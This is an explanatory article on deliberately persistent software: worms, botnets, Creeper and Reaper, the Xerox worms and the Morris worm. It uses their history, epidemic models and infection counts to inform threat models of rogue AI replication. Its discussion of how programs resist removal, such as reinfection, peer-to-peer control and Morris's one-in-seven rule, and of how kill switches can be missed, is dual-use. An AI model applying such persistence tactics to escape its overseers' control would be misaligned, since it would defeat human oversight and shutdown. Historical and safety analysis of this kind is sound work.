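# Worms, botnets and artificial life: what deliberately persistent software shows about rogue AI

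## Kinds of software persistence and how they are measured

Deliberately persistent software is written to keep running, spreading or obeying its operator after other people try to remove it. Programmers have made such software since the early 1970s, some as an experiment, some for money, some as a weapon, and a few to study evolution. The best-known examples are worms, viruses and botnets. The subject has drawn new interest because some AI researchers expect that an AI system could escape the control of the people responsible for it ("rogue AI") and copy itself from machine to machine without permission ("rogue replication"). How much about fifty years of experience with worms and botnets can teach us about AI that might try to persist depends on what "persist" means, and on counts of infected machines that are often much less reliable than they seem.

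### Basic terms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without needing a host file. A virus is code that spreads by inserting itself into other programs or files, and it does nothing until somebody runs one of them. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, drew this distinction after people disagreed about what to call a self-copying program that disrupted the internet in November 1988. The press called it a virus, as did two researchers, Eichin and Rochlis, who reasoned that the infected host was the internet as a whole. Others disliked "worm" because the earlier worms at Xerox's research laboratory had done useful work, while this program did damage. Spafford answered that intent and damage are hard to judge, and that programs should be named for how they spread.

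A botnet is a network of infected machines that an operator controls remotely, often through a central command server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the machines relay commands to one another, so there is no central server for the police to seize. Worms and botnets are overlapping categories, since an operator can use a worm to infect the machines that form a botnet.

A takedown removes the operator's control of a botnet, while cleanup, a separate job, removes the malicious program from the infected machines. For a takedown, defenders often redirect the infected machines to a server of their own, called a sinkhole. This lets them count the machines and cut them off from the operator. At the end of August 2026, US and European authorities moved against Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reported that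 the operation cut off more than 15,000 computers. Those computers still held the program, and CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* described finding and cleaning them as the longer task, which was only beginning.

A few programs also have a kill switch, a condition or signal that makes every copy stop. The 2017 worm WannaCry contained one by accident. The switch halted the attack after seven hours, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026).

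### Four kinds of persistence

A program can persist in at least four ways, and it can lose one while keeping the others. The meaning of "eradicated" therefore depends on which kind of persistence is meant.

| Kind | Hypothetical case | What "eradicated" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Host persistence: the program survives on one machine | An office laptop restarts overnight, and in the morning the program is running again | That laptop no longer holds the program |
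| Population persistence: some copies survive somewhere | Technicians clean 900 of 1,000 infected machines, and the remaining 100 infect new ones | No machine anywhere holds a working copy |
| Control persistence: the operator can still direct the copies | Police seize a command server, and the operator switches to a spare | The operator can reach no copy, though every copy may still be running |
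| Code persistence: the source code or its descendants stay in use | The botnet is gone, but a stranger builds another from its leaked code | Nobody keeps or reuses the code, which is close to impossible to verify |

Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices, shows how much the four can differ. The first known sample, from 2019, contained portions of an older botnet called Gafgyt, so Gafgyt's code persisted in somebody else's project. In late 2023 someone, either Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, pushed out a kill switch, an update that stopped and replaced the malicious program. Many observers described the result as a complete takedown. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored the network for ten months in 2025 and reported in *MoZombie* that they still found about 12,500 infected devices on an average day. Earlier studies had estimated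 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

Yet half of the individual infections ended within about ten and a half hours, and the mean infection lasted about two days. Mozi therefore has weak host persistence but very strong population persistence.

Control is harder to judge, because an outside observer can't tell whether an operator has lost control of a botnet or lost interest in it. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new instructions and no new version of the program, which suggests that nobody is running the botnet. They also warn that the devices still follow their old instructions and that its creators could revive the network.

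### The growth-and-removal model

The simplest model of population persistence needs two numbers. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, who followed virus incidents for IBM, call them the birth rate and the death rate. The birth rate, *b*, is the number of new infections that each infected machine causes per day. The death rate, *d*, is the chance per day that somebody discovers an infected machine and cleans it. While infected machines are still a small share of all machines, their number after *t* days is

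*I*(*t*) = *I*(0) × e^((*b* − *d*)*t*)

The infected population grows when *b* is larger than *d* and shrinks when it is smaller. Epidemiologists call the crossing point the epidemic threshold.

Suppose that a worm has infected 10,000 machines, that each infected machine causes 0.05 new infections per day, and that defenders clean 10% of infected machines per day. On the first day the worm gains about 500 machines and loses about 1,000. The net rate is −0.05 per day, so the infected population halves every ln 2 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 14 days. About 5,000 infected machines remain after two weeks and about 600 after eight weeks, and the expected number drops below one after roughly six months. The worm continues to infect new machines for most of that time, so new infections don't prove that defenders are losing. But if the removal rate falls from 10% to 4% per day, the infected population grows without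 any change to the worm's code, doubling every 69 days.

Growth slows as the worm runs out of uninfected machines. In the simplest version, where every machine can infect every other, the infected share levels off at 1 − *d*/*b*, so a birth rate five times the death rate gives a plateau of 80 percent. White and colleagues simulated 100 machines with that ratio and saw the infection climb and then level off. When they set the birth rate 10 percent below the death rate, the infection reached a few machines and died out. Even above the threshold, an infection that starts on a single machine dies out by chance with probability *d*/*b*, which is one in five when the birth rate is five times the death rate.

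In this model, a cleaned machine can catch the same infection again. This suits Mozi, because most of the devices it infects go unpatched. For the population to stay level, new infections must replace those that end. Mozi's infections last two days on average, so it needs several thousand new ones every day.

The model leaves out how the machines connect. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, by Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie, analyses a version in which cured machines stay immune. It shows that a small outbreak stays small if the ratio of the cure rate to the infection rate exceeds the network's spectral radius, a measure of how strongly its links can carry an infection. If every machine has ten neighbours, the spectral radius is ten, and the condition reduces to the simple rule that removal must outpace infection through all ten links combined. A hub linked to 100 otherwise isolated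 machines also has a spectral radius of ten, although the average machine has only about two links. The average number of links can therefore badly understate how much cleanup a network with hubs requires.

The rates also change over time. The Brain virus, first seen in 1987, spread on the diskettes used to start early personal computers. Once computers started from hard disks instead, Brain had few chances to copy itself and faded without any campaign against it. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) tried standard epidemic models on almost six years of data about Conficker, a worm from 2008. They abandoned the models because these assume constant rates, which is tolerable over a few weeks but not over years. They instead used a curve that rises to a peak and then falls by a steady percentage. In the median country the fall was 37 percent a year, so the infected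 population halved about every eighteen months, compared with every fourteen days in the worked example.

### Why counts disagree

The model depends on a count of infected machines, which is usually impossible to get. A sinkhole records internet addresses, the numbers that networks use to deliver traffic. Internet providers give their customers new addresses from time to time, so one infected computer can appear under dozens of addresses. Households and offices often share one address among all their machines, so several infected computers can also appear as one.

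Counts of addresses can far exceed the number of infected machines. The Conficker sinkhole logged 223 million addresses in 2009, while eWeek's *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses* says the usual estimates of the worm's size started at about 7 million machines. Address counts also distort comparisons between countries. Asghari and colleagues explain that a Dutch subscriber may keep one address for months while a German subscriber typically gets a new one every 24 hours, so a weekly count makes Germany look much worse than it is. They used the average number of addresses per hour instead. That figure is too low as a total because it misses every machine that is off, but it works well enough for following a trend.

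Short windows miss some machines, because people switch them off at night and night falls at different times around the world. Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, propose a correction that allows for longer windows. If a provider reassigns addresses every *d* days (not the death rate *d* above) and the count runs for *T* days, a machine that stays online throughout appears under (*d* + *T*)/*d* addresses on average. If a one-week count finds 8,000 addresses, daily reassignment implies about 1,000 machines, since each appears under eight addresses on average, while monthly reassignment implies about 6,500. Böck and colleagues apply the calculation to each provider separately. Over 28-day windows, they estimate that it was 51.6 percent more accurate than the best earlier techniques for one botnet, Hajime, and 69.1 percent more accurate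 for another, Mirai.

Even with a perfect counting method, researchers would still have to decide what to count. Monrose (2007), in *Size Matters, But What Does It Mean?*, separates a botnet's footprint, all the machines it has infected over its lifetime, from its live population, the machines connected to the operator at one moment. The footprint measures how widely the infection spread, and the live population measures what the operator could do with it at that moment. *Large Botnets May Not Be So Big After All*, from the same study, reports that some footprints exceeded 100,000 machines while live populations were normally a few thousand. Another part of the study, *One Botnet to Rule Them All*, added up every botnet its researchers had tracked and got 1,153,371 machines by user name but only 426,279 by address. Neither total accounts for machines that belonged to several botnets at once.

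XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* describes a more recent case, a botnet made up mainly of Android television boxes. XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company Qianxin, took over one of Kimwolf's command server names and counted 1.36 million addresses on 3 December 2025, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December. Many addresses appeared on more than one day, so the total was about 2.7 million different addresses. The count peaked on the second day partly because other defenders had just disabled some of Kimwolf's usual command servers, and the machines that lost contact turned to the one XLab held. Soon afterwards the operators moved the botnet to new servers, and XLab's daily count fell to around 200,000 even though there had been no mass cleanup.

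XLab concludes that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices, and calls this conservative because it could see only part of the botnet. That is reasonable, but 1.8 million is a less certain minimum than it sounds, because a count of IP addresses can exceed the number of infected machines. For an earlier botnet, Torpig, a daily count of addresses was 36.5 percent higher than the number of machines.

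Counts of infections also rise when more people check for them. In early 1992, news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe hard disks on 6 March, and incident reports reached record levels in the two weeks before that date. White and colleagues found that reports rose because worried owners had checked their machines, not because the viruses had begun to spread faster. The owners found Stoned, a more common virus, about three times as often as Michelangelo. Money can also inflate the figures. In 2011, the European Union's network security agency warned that botnet estimates were inaccurate because there was a lot of incentive to exaggerate, eWeek reported.

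### What counts as deliberate

Persistence is deliberate when somebody designed the program to survive removal or failure, or to keep copying itself. Plenty of software lasts without any such design. A company may still run a payroll program from the 1980s because replacing it would cost too much, and a popular text editor is installed on millions of machines because their owners want it. If an owner deletes either one, nothing brings it back. The definition covers useful programs, such as the Xerox worms, and failed ones, such as a virus that was meant to spread but died out within a week. Digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that live and evolve inside a simulated computer, are a borderline case because researchers write the first copying program and leave much of the rest to selection.

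The two kinds of persistence often work together. Mozi's developers designed its copying and its peer-to-peer network, but it persists without them because there are still old devices that nobody patches or replaces. The newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022. In September 2025 its infections in Pakistan rose sharply, with infected sources at one internet provider increasing from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues found no new version of Mozi behind the rise. Their best guess, which they could not confirm, is that somebody had connected a batch of outdated equipment.

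## Creeper and the Xerox worm: the first self-moving programs

The first programs that moved themselves from computer to computer ran with the permission of the people whose machines they used, but one of them, a worm at Xerox, still got out of its builders' control. The programmers wanted to keep jobs running when a single machine failed and to use idle computers. A research company on the US East Coast did the earliest work in the early 1970s, and Xerox's laboratory in California had taken the idea further by 1980.

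### Creeper and Reaper

Robert Thomas wrote Creeper at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that did research on the ARPANET, the US defence research network from which the internet grew. Creeper ran on computers that used BBN's TENEX operating system, one machine at a time. It would start printing a file, stop, connect to another TENEX machine, move there with its files and working state, and start running again. This account comes from *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982), which drew on help from people who had worked on the ARPANET.

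Thomas wanted to show that a running job did not have to stay on one computer. *Natural Communication with Computers* (Sutherland and Thomas, 1974), the final report on BBN's project, gives two uses for this: spreading work across machines and keeping it going when one of them fails. Ray Tomlinson, a colleague at BBN, gave another example in OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014). When everyone on the East Coast was busy computing, a job could move to a West Coast machine, where it was still early morning. Creeper was only a demonstration and gained nothing by moving.

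BBN then used the technique in McROSS, an air traffic simulation that ran on several computers at once. A block of simulated airspace could pause, move to another computer and resume. By 1974 Sutherland and Thomas regarded moving a job as relatively straightforward. They were less sure when a job should move, or how a computer should check the identity of a program that arrived without a user.

Sutherland and Thomas also discussed persistence as a way to make systems reliable. A TENEX mail program kept trying to deliver a message until the recipient's computer came back. In an early version of RSEXEC, BBN's system for sharing resources between computers, working server processes repeatedly tried to restart any that had stopped. Sutherland and Thomas wanted people to be able to set how long such a program would keep trying, and to have a convenient way to stop programs that ran on many computers.

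Tomlinson later wrote a version of Creeper that sometimes copied itself instead of just moving. Four decades on, he couldn't recall exactly why, but he thought he had imagined a program that found signs of more data elsewhere and sent a copy to process it. Each copy would end when its work was done, but a bug might send copies back to the same data repeatedly, and they would multiply. Reaper, his answer to that possibility, moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logged them out. Asked about his motive, Tomlinson said he wrote Reaper purely for the satisfaction of having done it, so he was probably not responding to an emergency.

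The one difficulty with Reaper was determining when it had finished. Tomlinson solved this by keeping track of the machines it visited. He estimated that there were about 28 TENEX sites, few enough for Reaper to visit every one unless part of the network became disconnected.

### What later accounts added

Creeper is now famous as the first computer virus. May writes in *Electronic Pathogens* that it "infected the ARPANET" and led to the first antivirus program. In a story that circulated in the 1980s, Creeper's copies crowded out useful work at a corporate laboratory until Reaper destroyed them.

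Tomlinson, who called Creeper "more like an allergy test than a common cold", recalled that the operators of the other machines were collaborators and that BBN needed their permission to install the software Creeper relied on. The team ran Creeper a few times without problems, mostly on BBN's own machines for debugging, then a couple of times across the wider network and a couple of times for the demonstration.

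Some details are also uncertain. Kopriva (2021), in *50 years of malware?*, checked the claim that Creeper first ran on 16 March 1971 and found trustworthy support only for "some point in 1971". March looks too early, because Sutherland and Thomas date the start of BBN's distributed computing project to July. They count only four TENEX machines on the network at that time, so Tomlinson's figure of 28 probably comes from a later year, unless Creeper itself dates from later too.

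Creeper supposedly printed the message "I'm the creeper, catch me if you can". The message may well be genuine, but neither Sutherland and Thomas's description of the program nor Shoch and Hupp's mentions it, and Tomlinson kept no code that could show whether Creeper printed it.

Kopriva thinks Creeper was probably the first worm, which is fair for Tomlinson's version. Thomas's original is a doubtful case, because it removed itself from each machine as it left, so there was never more than one copy.

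### How the Xerox worms worked

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network. Many of them did nothing at night except run a memory test. Shoch and Hupp preferred to see the Altos as one computer with 100 processors, "in search of a program to run". *Worms and Distributed Computations* (Cox, 2008) explains that an Alto could hold only one program in memory at a time, so a machine running the memory test was free for other work.

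Shoch and Hupp first described the experiments in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* in May 1980. They took the name from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a "tapeworm" program spreads through a network and nobody can kill it.

A Xerox worm consisted of segments, each running on its own Alto. In the simplest design, every segment carried a number that set how many machines the whole worm should have. If the worm was short of a segment, it recruited one in a few steps:

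1. An existing segment queried the other machines in order of their network addresses until it got a reply from an idle one.
2. It requested that the idle machine restart over the network, as Altos routinely did.
3. It supplied a copy of its own program for the machine to load.

A segment of the Xerox worm could not force out a program that was already running. The arrangement worked because the memory test included a reply to the segment's query.

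The segments exchanged regular status messages. If one went too long without sending any, the others dropped it from their lists and one of them looked for a replacement. In a worm of *n* segments, each round of updates took *n*(*n* − 1) messages, which is 12 for four segments but 9,900 for a hundred. Many worms had only three or four segments, enough to survive the loss of a machine. For bigger jobs, Shoch and Hupp could combine several small worms.

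With this design, a worm had population persistence but almost no host persistence. A user who wanted an Alto back restarted it, and the worm found another machine. The worm left nothing on the restarted Alto, because its programs never wrote to a local disk. Shoch and Hupp had left out disk-access software so that colleagues who forgot a disk in an idle machine wouldn't have to worry about it.

### What the worms were for

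The first worm's only task was to keep itself running. People reclaimed their machines too rarely for a proper test, so Shoch and Hupp added a timer that ended each segment after a random interval. In terms of the growth-and-removal model, they raised the removal rate to see whether the worm could replace lost segments fast enough. Unlike the infections in that model, a Xerox worm was supposed to stop growing when it reached its set size.

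Later worms ran applications on the machines they gathered. One displayed pictures on screens around the building, including a cartoon of the day for people arriving at work. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned users at the time they had requested. Every segment held the full list of calls, so none would be lost if one machine failed. In a third application, a master computer divided the frames of an animation among the segments, which computed them in parallel.

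The most practical application was a test of the network. Shoch and Hupp knew that some pairs of Altos had more trouble communicating than others, but finding those pairs meant running a test program on every available machine, which was very awkward to do by hand. A three-segment worm loaded the program onto as many as 120 machines, and each then tried to exchange messages with all the others. One test covered 11,396 combinations of sender and receiver. If all 120 machines had reloaded the memory test at once when the network test ended, they could have overwhelmed the server that supplied it, so each waited a more or less random time before restarting.

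### The night a worm got out of control

Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines to exercise the control mechanism. The next morning they found dozens of Altos dead, apparently crashed. Restarting them didn't help. A restarted Alto went back to its memory test, which made it available to the worm, and a surviving segment soon loaded the worm program onto it. The program started and promptly crashed, which left the worm still short of a segment, so it kept searching for machines.

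Shoch and Hupp never established the cause of the crashes. They guessed that a copy of the program had been corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly on a new one. If so, the number of working segments need not have grown that night. A handful could have crashed one idle machine after another, because the worm was programmed to add segments until it reached its set size, and no new segment survived long enough to count.

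Nobody knew which machines held the surviving segments. The building was large, and some of the Altos were in rooms that were locked that morning, so the staff couldn't go round and shut them all down.

Shoch and Hupp had built an emergency stop into the worm mechanism because of an "ill-formed but very real concern" about this sort of accident. A separate control program could send a special message over the network, and any running segment that received it would stop, whatever else it was doing. They sent the message, and all worm activity stopped.

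Even in this first accident, takedown and cleanup were separate tasks. The stop signal ended the worm but left about 100 crashed Altos around the building. A crashed Alto could not be restarted over the network, so somebody had to walk up to each one.

Shoch and Hupp were experimenting with their own program and not trying to evade anyone, but they still couldn't fully explain why some worms grew. They identified several possible causes. If a connection worked in only one direction, one segment might detect no fault while another registered a member as missing and added a new one. A temporary break in the network could have the same effect. If a worm had two segments, one on each side of the break, each would start a replacement for the other, and when the connection came back there would be two worms on four machines. Overcorrecting was also a problem, because worms that replaced lost segments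 too slowly died out.

Shoch and Hupp responded by having segments exchange more information. A segment that kept failing to receive reports shut itself down, on the assumption that it was the faulty one. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network, kept a log, and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a limit. After the initial test period, the worms ran flawlessly until somebody deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

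### Why this worm was easy to stop

Almost everything about the setting favoured the people trying to stop the worm. Xerox owned the computers, so nobody needed a court order or the cooperation of thousands of strangers. One message could reach the surviving segments over the local network, and the crashed machines were all within walking distance. The staff had the program's code and knew what it would do when the message arrived. No hostile operator was changing the worm to keep it running. Defenders had few of these advantages against the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988.

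The prepared kill switch mattered most, because the staff could use it before they understood what had gone wrong. WannaCry's switch was accidental, and outsiders had to discover it. But a stop signal works only if every surviving copy is running, can receive the message and still has the code that responds to it. The fault that night evidently left that code intact. A segment cut off by a broken connection would have missed the message and could have started spreading to other machines again later, just as a copy of Creeper on a disconnected machine could have escaped Reaper.

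Stopping a self-copying program without a prepared signal could take far longer, even when it was harmless and confined to one company. Dewdney's 1985 *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats* retells a second-hand story from David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about a guessing game called Animal. A programmer had made the game copy itself into other users' directories so everyone would have the same version. It spread through the company as employees who changed divisions took it to new machines, and the copies began to clog the disks. Eventually someone released a new version that copied itself twice whenever anybody played, hoping it would overwrite all the old ones. After a year, on a date set in advance, each copy of the new version played one last game, displayed a goodbye message and deleted itself.

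## The Morris worm of 1988

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that had no stop signal and ran on computers without their owners' consent. It spread across the United States overnight, but most sites had removed it within two days. Morris had added a rule to make the worm harder to remove, and that rule was one reason people noticed it so quickly.

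### From release to removal

Morris started work on the worm in October. Cornell's mail logs show tests from 19 October, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis's (1989) account of how their team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took the worm apart. In its ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit said that he released the finished worm from a computer at MIT to hide its connection with Cornell.

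Accounts of when the worm started differ by more than two hours. The mail logs point to 5:02 pm Eastern time, but a Cornell commission put the release shortly after 7:26 pm, according to Meredith's *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (1989). Spafford's chronology has the worm reaching the RAND Corporation in California at 6:30 pm Eastern, which would rule out the later time if it were correct. But Spafford may have copied a Pacific time without converting it, because Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* gives 6:24 pm Pacific (9:24 pm Eastern) for RAND.

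The worm reached a gateway machine at the University of California, Berkeley, at 10:04 pm, and staff soon noticed that the machine was unusually busy. Before midnight they had identified two of the ways the worm got in. A NASA researcher working with them sent a warning at about 2:30 am on Thursday, and Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted a first fix just before 6 am.

That repair closed only one route, and on Thursday afternoon staff at Purdue University found that repaired machines had caught the worm again. Bostic posted further repairs that evening, but they arrived corrupted, and many sites had to wait until Friday for usable ones. Meanwhile, Purdue had found a simple way to block infection without changing system software. By Friday morning, the teams at MIT and Berkeley had each reconstructed the worm's code. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, states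 that most sites were clear by Friday evening.

Most machines were back on the network by Tuesday 8 November. A few copies of the worm lasted much longer, and network monitors recorded infection attempts until early December.

### How it spread

The worm ran on Sun-3 workstations and VAX computers that ran versions of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. It exploited flaws in two standard programs, one that delivered mail and one that looked up information about users. It also guessed passwords and used arrangements that let users log in from one machine to another without one. Some sites told Spafford that it had quickly guessed more than half of their passwords.

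After the worm broke into a machine, a short starter program fetched the rest of it from the attacking machine. The new copy then searched local files and network settings for other machines to attack. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, stresses that each copy used only information it found locally. The copies sent nothing back to Morris and took no instructions from him, so he could not follow the worm's progress or control it.

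Each copy ran in memory under the name of an ordinary Unix program and deleted its own files from the disk. Restarting the machine removed the worm, so its host persistence was weak. But the worm could reinfect a machine that was still vulnerable within minutes, often from another machine on the same local network. Staff at MIT's Statistics Center spent part of Thursday clearing their machines and could not understand why the worm kept coming back.

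### The one-in-seven rule

Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. Several copies on one machine would slow it down, so a new copy checked whether another was already running. If it found one, a random draw decided which of the two would stop.

Administrators could use this check as a defence by programming a machine to report falsely that it already had a copy. To get round this, according to the Second Circuit, Morris had the worm duplicate itself every seventh time it received a "yes". Spafford and Seeley, who worked from the code, say instead that each new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check. Spafford calls such copies "immortal" because they never shut themselves down.

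Morris expected restarts to clear the extra copies, since owners typically shut a machine down every week or two. Whether that would work depended on how often the worm reinfected a machine. If a machine receives *r* new copies a day and its owner restarts it every *T* days, about *rT*/7 immortal copies build up between restarts. With one new copy a week and a weekly restart, that is a seventh of a copy on average, which nobody would notice. But one machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 of the copies would have been immortal.

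Morris had badly underestimated *r*, which also rose as the worm spread. Every copy attacked other machines, so a machine with many copies infected its neighbours faster.

Seeley recorded the worm's effect on the main computer science machine at the University of Utah. On a normal evening, an average of 0.5 to 2 jobs were waiting to run. The average reached 16 within 72 minutes of infection, and five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 processes and became unusable. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed the copies of the worm and later shut the machine down. Half an hour after the shutdown, the worm was back and the average had reached 37, even though Forys was still killing copies.

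Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload, while Seeley treats it as one of several. A copy that lost the draw kept guessing passwords for some time before it stopped. New copies also had no record of the machines their parents had infected, so they attacked those machines again, including the parent's own. Eichin and Rochlis add that the check often failed when several copies started within seconds of each other or when the machine was slow. A copy whose check failed could become permanent too, so the limit on copies weakened as the overload grew.

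Nobody measured how much each fault contributed. But even if the check had worked perfectly, the one-in-seven rule would have let copies accumulate on any machine the worm reinfected often.

The overload exposed the worm, though some people mistook its cause at first. Staff at MIT's Media Lab thought one of their own programs was out of control, killed the processes and went out for dinner before they realised it was a worm. Spafford suspected a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. Eichin and Rochlis nevertheless consider reinfection critical to the worm's failure, because it slowed so many machines that people investigated and fought back.

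The rule hurt Morris more than it helped him. It guarded against a defence that administrators could use only once they knew about the worm, and it helped alert them to the worm.

Testing the worm first might have revealed the problem. Seeley's analysis suggests that an isolated test network would not have gone quiet, because new copies kept attacking machines that already had the worm. Doug McIlroy, a Unix pioneer, disagreed in a post on the Unix history mailing list TUHS (2017). He argued that such a test would have "proved" the worm safe, since everything would go quiet once it had infected every machine.

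### What Morris intended

According to the Second Circuit, Morris meant the worm to demonstrate that security on computer networks was inadequate. The court held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended to gain access without authorization, but not that he intended the damage that followed.

Spafford, writing before the trial, called the motive a mystery. People had suggested everything from a failed experiment to subconscious revenge on Morris's father, chief scientist at the government's National Computer Security Center. Spafford found no code meant to damage machines, and he thought Morris could easily have added some. But the worm also had no mechanism to halt its spread, and starting it took a complicated command. He concluded that Morris was unlikely to have released it by accident or to have meant it to stay small.

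The Cornell commission also had to speculate, because Morris declined an interview on his lawyer's advice. Meredith reports that the commission called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences". It regarded greater awareness of security as an accidental by-product of the worm and rejected it as a defence. It also thought the act was out of character, since Morris had previously worked to improve computer security.

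Morris's behaviour that night suggests he had not wanted the overload. When he saw how fast the worm was spreading, he contacted Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping it. Seeley quotes Sudduth as saying that the gist of a message he had received was "I'm sorry."

The secrecy is harder to reconcile with a demonstration. An unnoticed worm would demonstrate nothing until Morris revealed it, and the appeal ruling describes no plan to do so. Orman suggests that the main attraction may have been the idea of a program running unseen on computers everywhere, which nobody had yet achieved. This explanation fits the worm's design well, but it is a guess.

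Another popular explanation has less support. Toohey (2025) writes in *The Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet in 1988* that Morris wanted to count the computers on the network. The worm contained code apparently meant to send a one-byte message to a Berkeley machine after about one in fifteen infections, which could have given a rough count. But a bug kept the code from sending anything, and investigators found no program at Berkeley to receive the messages. Spafford thought the code might have been meant to cast suspicion on Berkeley.

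### How many machines, and how much damage

The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines began with a television interview. On Thursday night a Boston news crew spoke to two MIT officials, who said that the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 percent "a pure guess". Journalists applied that rate to all 60,000 computers and got 6,000, and some then reported "at least" 6,000.

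GAO objected that other sites did not necessarily have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. The share varied widely. At SRI International, a research institute in California, the worm infected between a third and a half of the more than 120 machines in one centre. At the University of Pennsylvania, it attacked repeatedly but found no vulnerable machines. Extrapolating from these two sites to the whole internet would give estimates ranging from zero to 20,000 or more infections.

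Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and computer administrator then at Harvard, wrote in his book *The Cuckoo's Egg* that he had surveyed the network and found 2,000 computers infected within fifteen hours. He is probably the unnamed Harvard researcher in GAO's report who queried users over the internet and estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected.

| Source | Infected machines | Share of 60,000 | Basis |
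|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports, 1988 | 6,000 | 10% | Guess about MIT, applied to the whole internet |
| Stoll | 2,000 within fifteen hours | 3.3% | Survey of the network |
| Harvard researcher, in GAO | 1,000 to 3,000 | 1.7% to 5% | Queries to users |
| Spafford, 1989 | Under 3,000 | Less than 5% | No count given |
| Orman, 2003 | At least 3,000 | "One computer in 20" | No count given |

Fifteen years after the worm, Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* raised his figure to between 3,000 and 6,000 machines, citing "some estimates" but no new count. Stoll's figure is the best supported because it came from asking sites about their own machines. It may be somewhat low, since many sites had disconnected and could not have answered. Two to three thousand machines, or 3 to 5 percent of the internet, is therefore a more defensible estimate than 6,000.

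The damage figures are even less reliable. The range of $100,000 to $10 million came from the same Harvard researcher, although people sometimes treat it as official because GAO published it. NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its losses at $72,500 and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at $100,000, mostly in staff time. If those figures are right, the bottom of the range is too low, since these two sites alone lost $172,500. The Second Circuit gives estimates of $200 to more than $53,000 for individual sites.

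*Viruses* (Zalud, 1989), an article in a security trade magazine, repeated an estimate of $96 million for 6,200 computers, nearly ten times the $10 million at the top of the range in GAO's report. That is about $15,500 per machine, although the worm destroyed no files.

### Why it was gone within days

Berkeley's programmers maintained the software that the worm exploited, so they could find the flaws in the source code and write fixes. According to Seeley, about 40 important Unix administrators and supporters also happened to be in Berkeley that Thursday for an annual workshop. Elsewhere, people telephoned colleagues they already knew, and Spafford set up a mailing list that grew to more than 300 recipients. Participants at a government review meeting on 8 November credited the quick result almost entirely to this informal network.

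Killing a copy of the worm or restarting a machine raised the removal rate in the growth-and-removal model, but the worm could immediately reinfect the machine. Fully repairing a machine prevented reinfection, so each repair also reduced the number of targets left.

The worm stayed the same during the day and a half that the teams at MIT and Berkeley spent studying it. Morris had no way to send it new instructions, and by Thursday morning he wanted it stopped. If an operator had been releasing new versions to get around the repairs, some of the teams' work might have been out of date before they finished it.

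Without a control channel, Morris also had no way to send a stop message like the one that ended the Xerox accident. He could only appeal to administrators, and his warning arrived too late. Sudduth posted it at 3:34 am on Thursday, but a mail gateway on its route was shut down to fight the worm. The message reached MIT's main mail machine on Saturday morning, about 50 hours later.

Many sites made the mistake of disconnecting from the network or turning off mail. Full disconnection kept the worm out, but turning off only mail left its other routes open and cut administrators off from advice about repairs. Berkeley and MIT stayed connected throughout, which let them exchange code. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that sites that disconnected at the first sign of trouble had hurt both themselves and everyone else.

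Sites without experts had a harder time. GAO found that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had received conflicting repairs and had no Unix specialist to choose between them. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied repairs for the two flaws. One explained that it had to prepare about twelve versions of a single repair for its different machines and systems.

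The teams at MIT and Berkeley withheld their reconstructed source code because they worried that somebody could add a destructive line or two and release the worm again. Experts told the GAO that a slightly altered worm could have erased files or gone unnoticed for weeks. But as Seeley pointed out, thousands of computers already held copies of the worm, so withholding the source made reuse harder without preventing it.

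### The conviction and the founding of CERT

The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* summarized the Cornell commission's view that the worm was neither the creation of a genius nor the act of a criminal. A jury nevertheless convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which GAO had described as untried in such cases. In May 1990 the court fined him $10,050 and put him on probation for three years. He also had to do 400 hours of community service and pay for his own supervision.

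On appeal, Morris argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access, since he had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and to send mail to others. The Second Circuit rejected this argument and upheld his conviction in 1991, reasoning that he had used the mail program to get into machines where he had no account, rather than to send mail.

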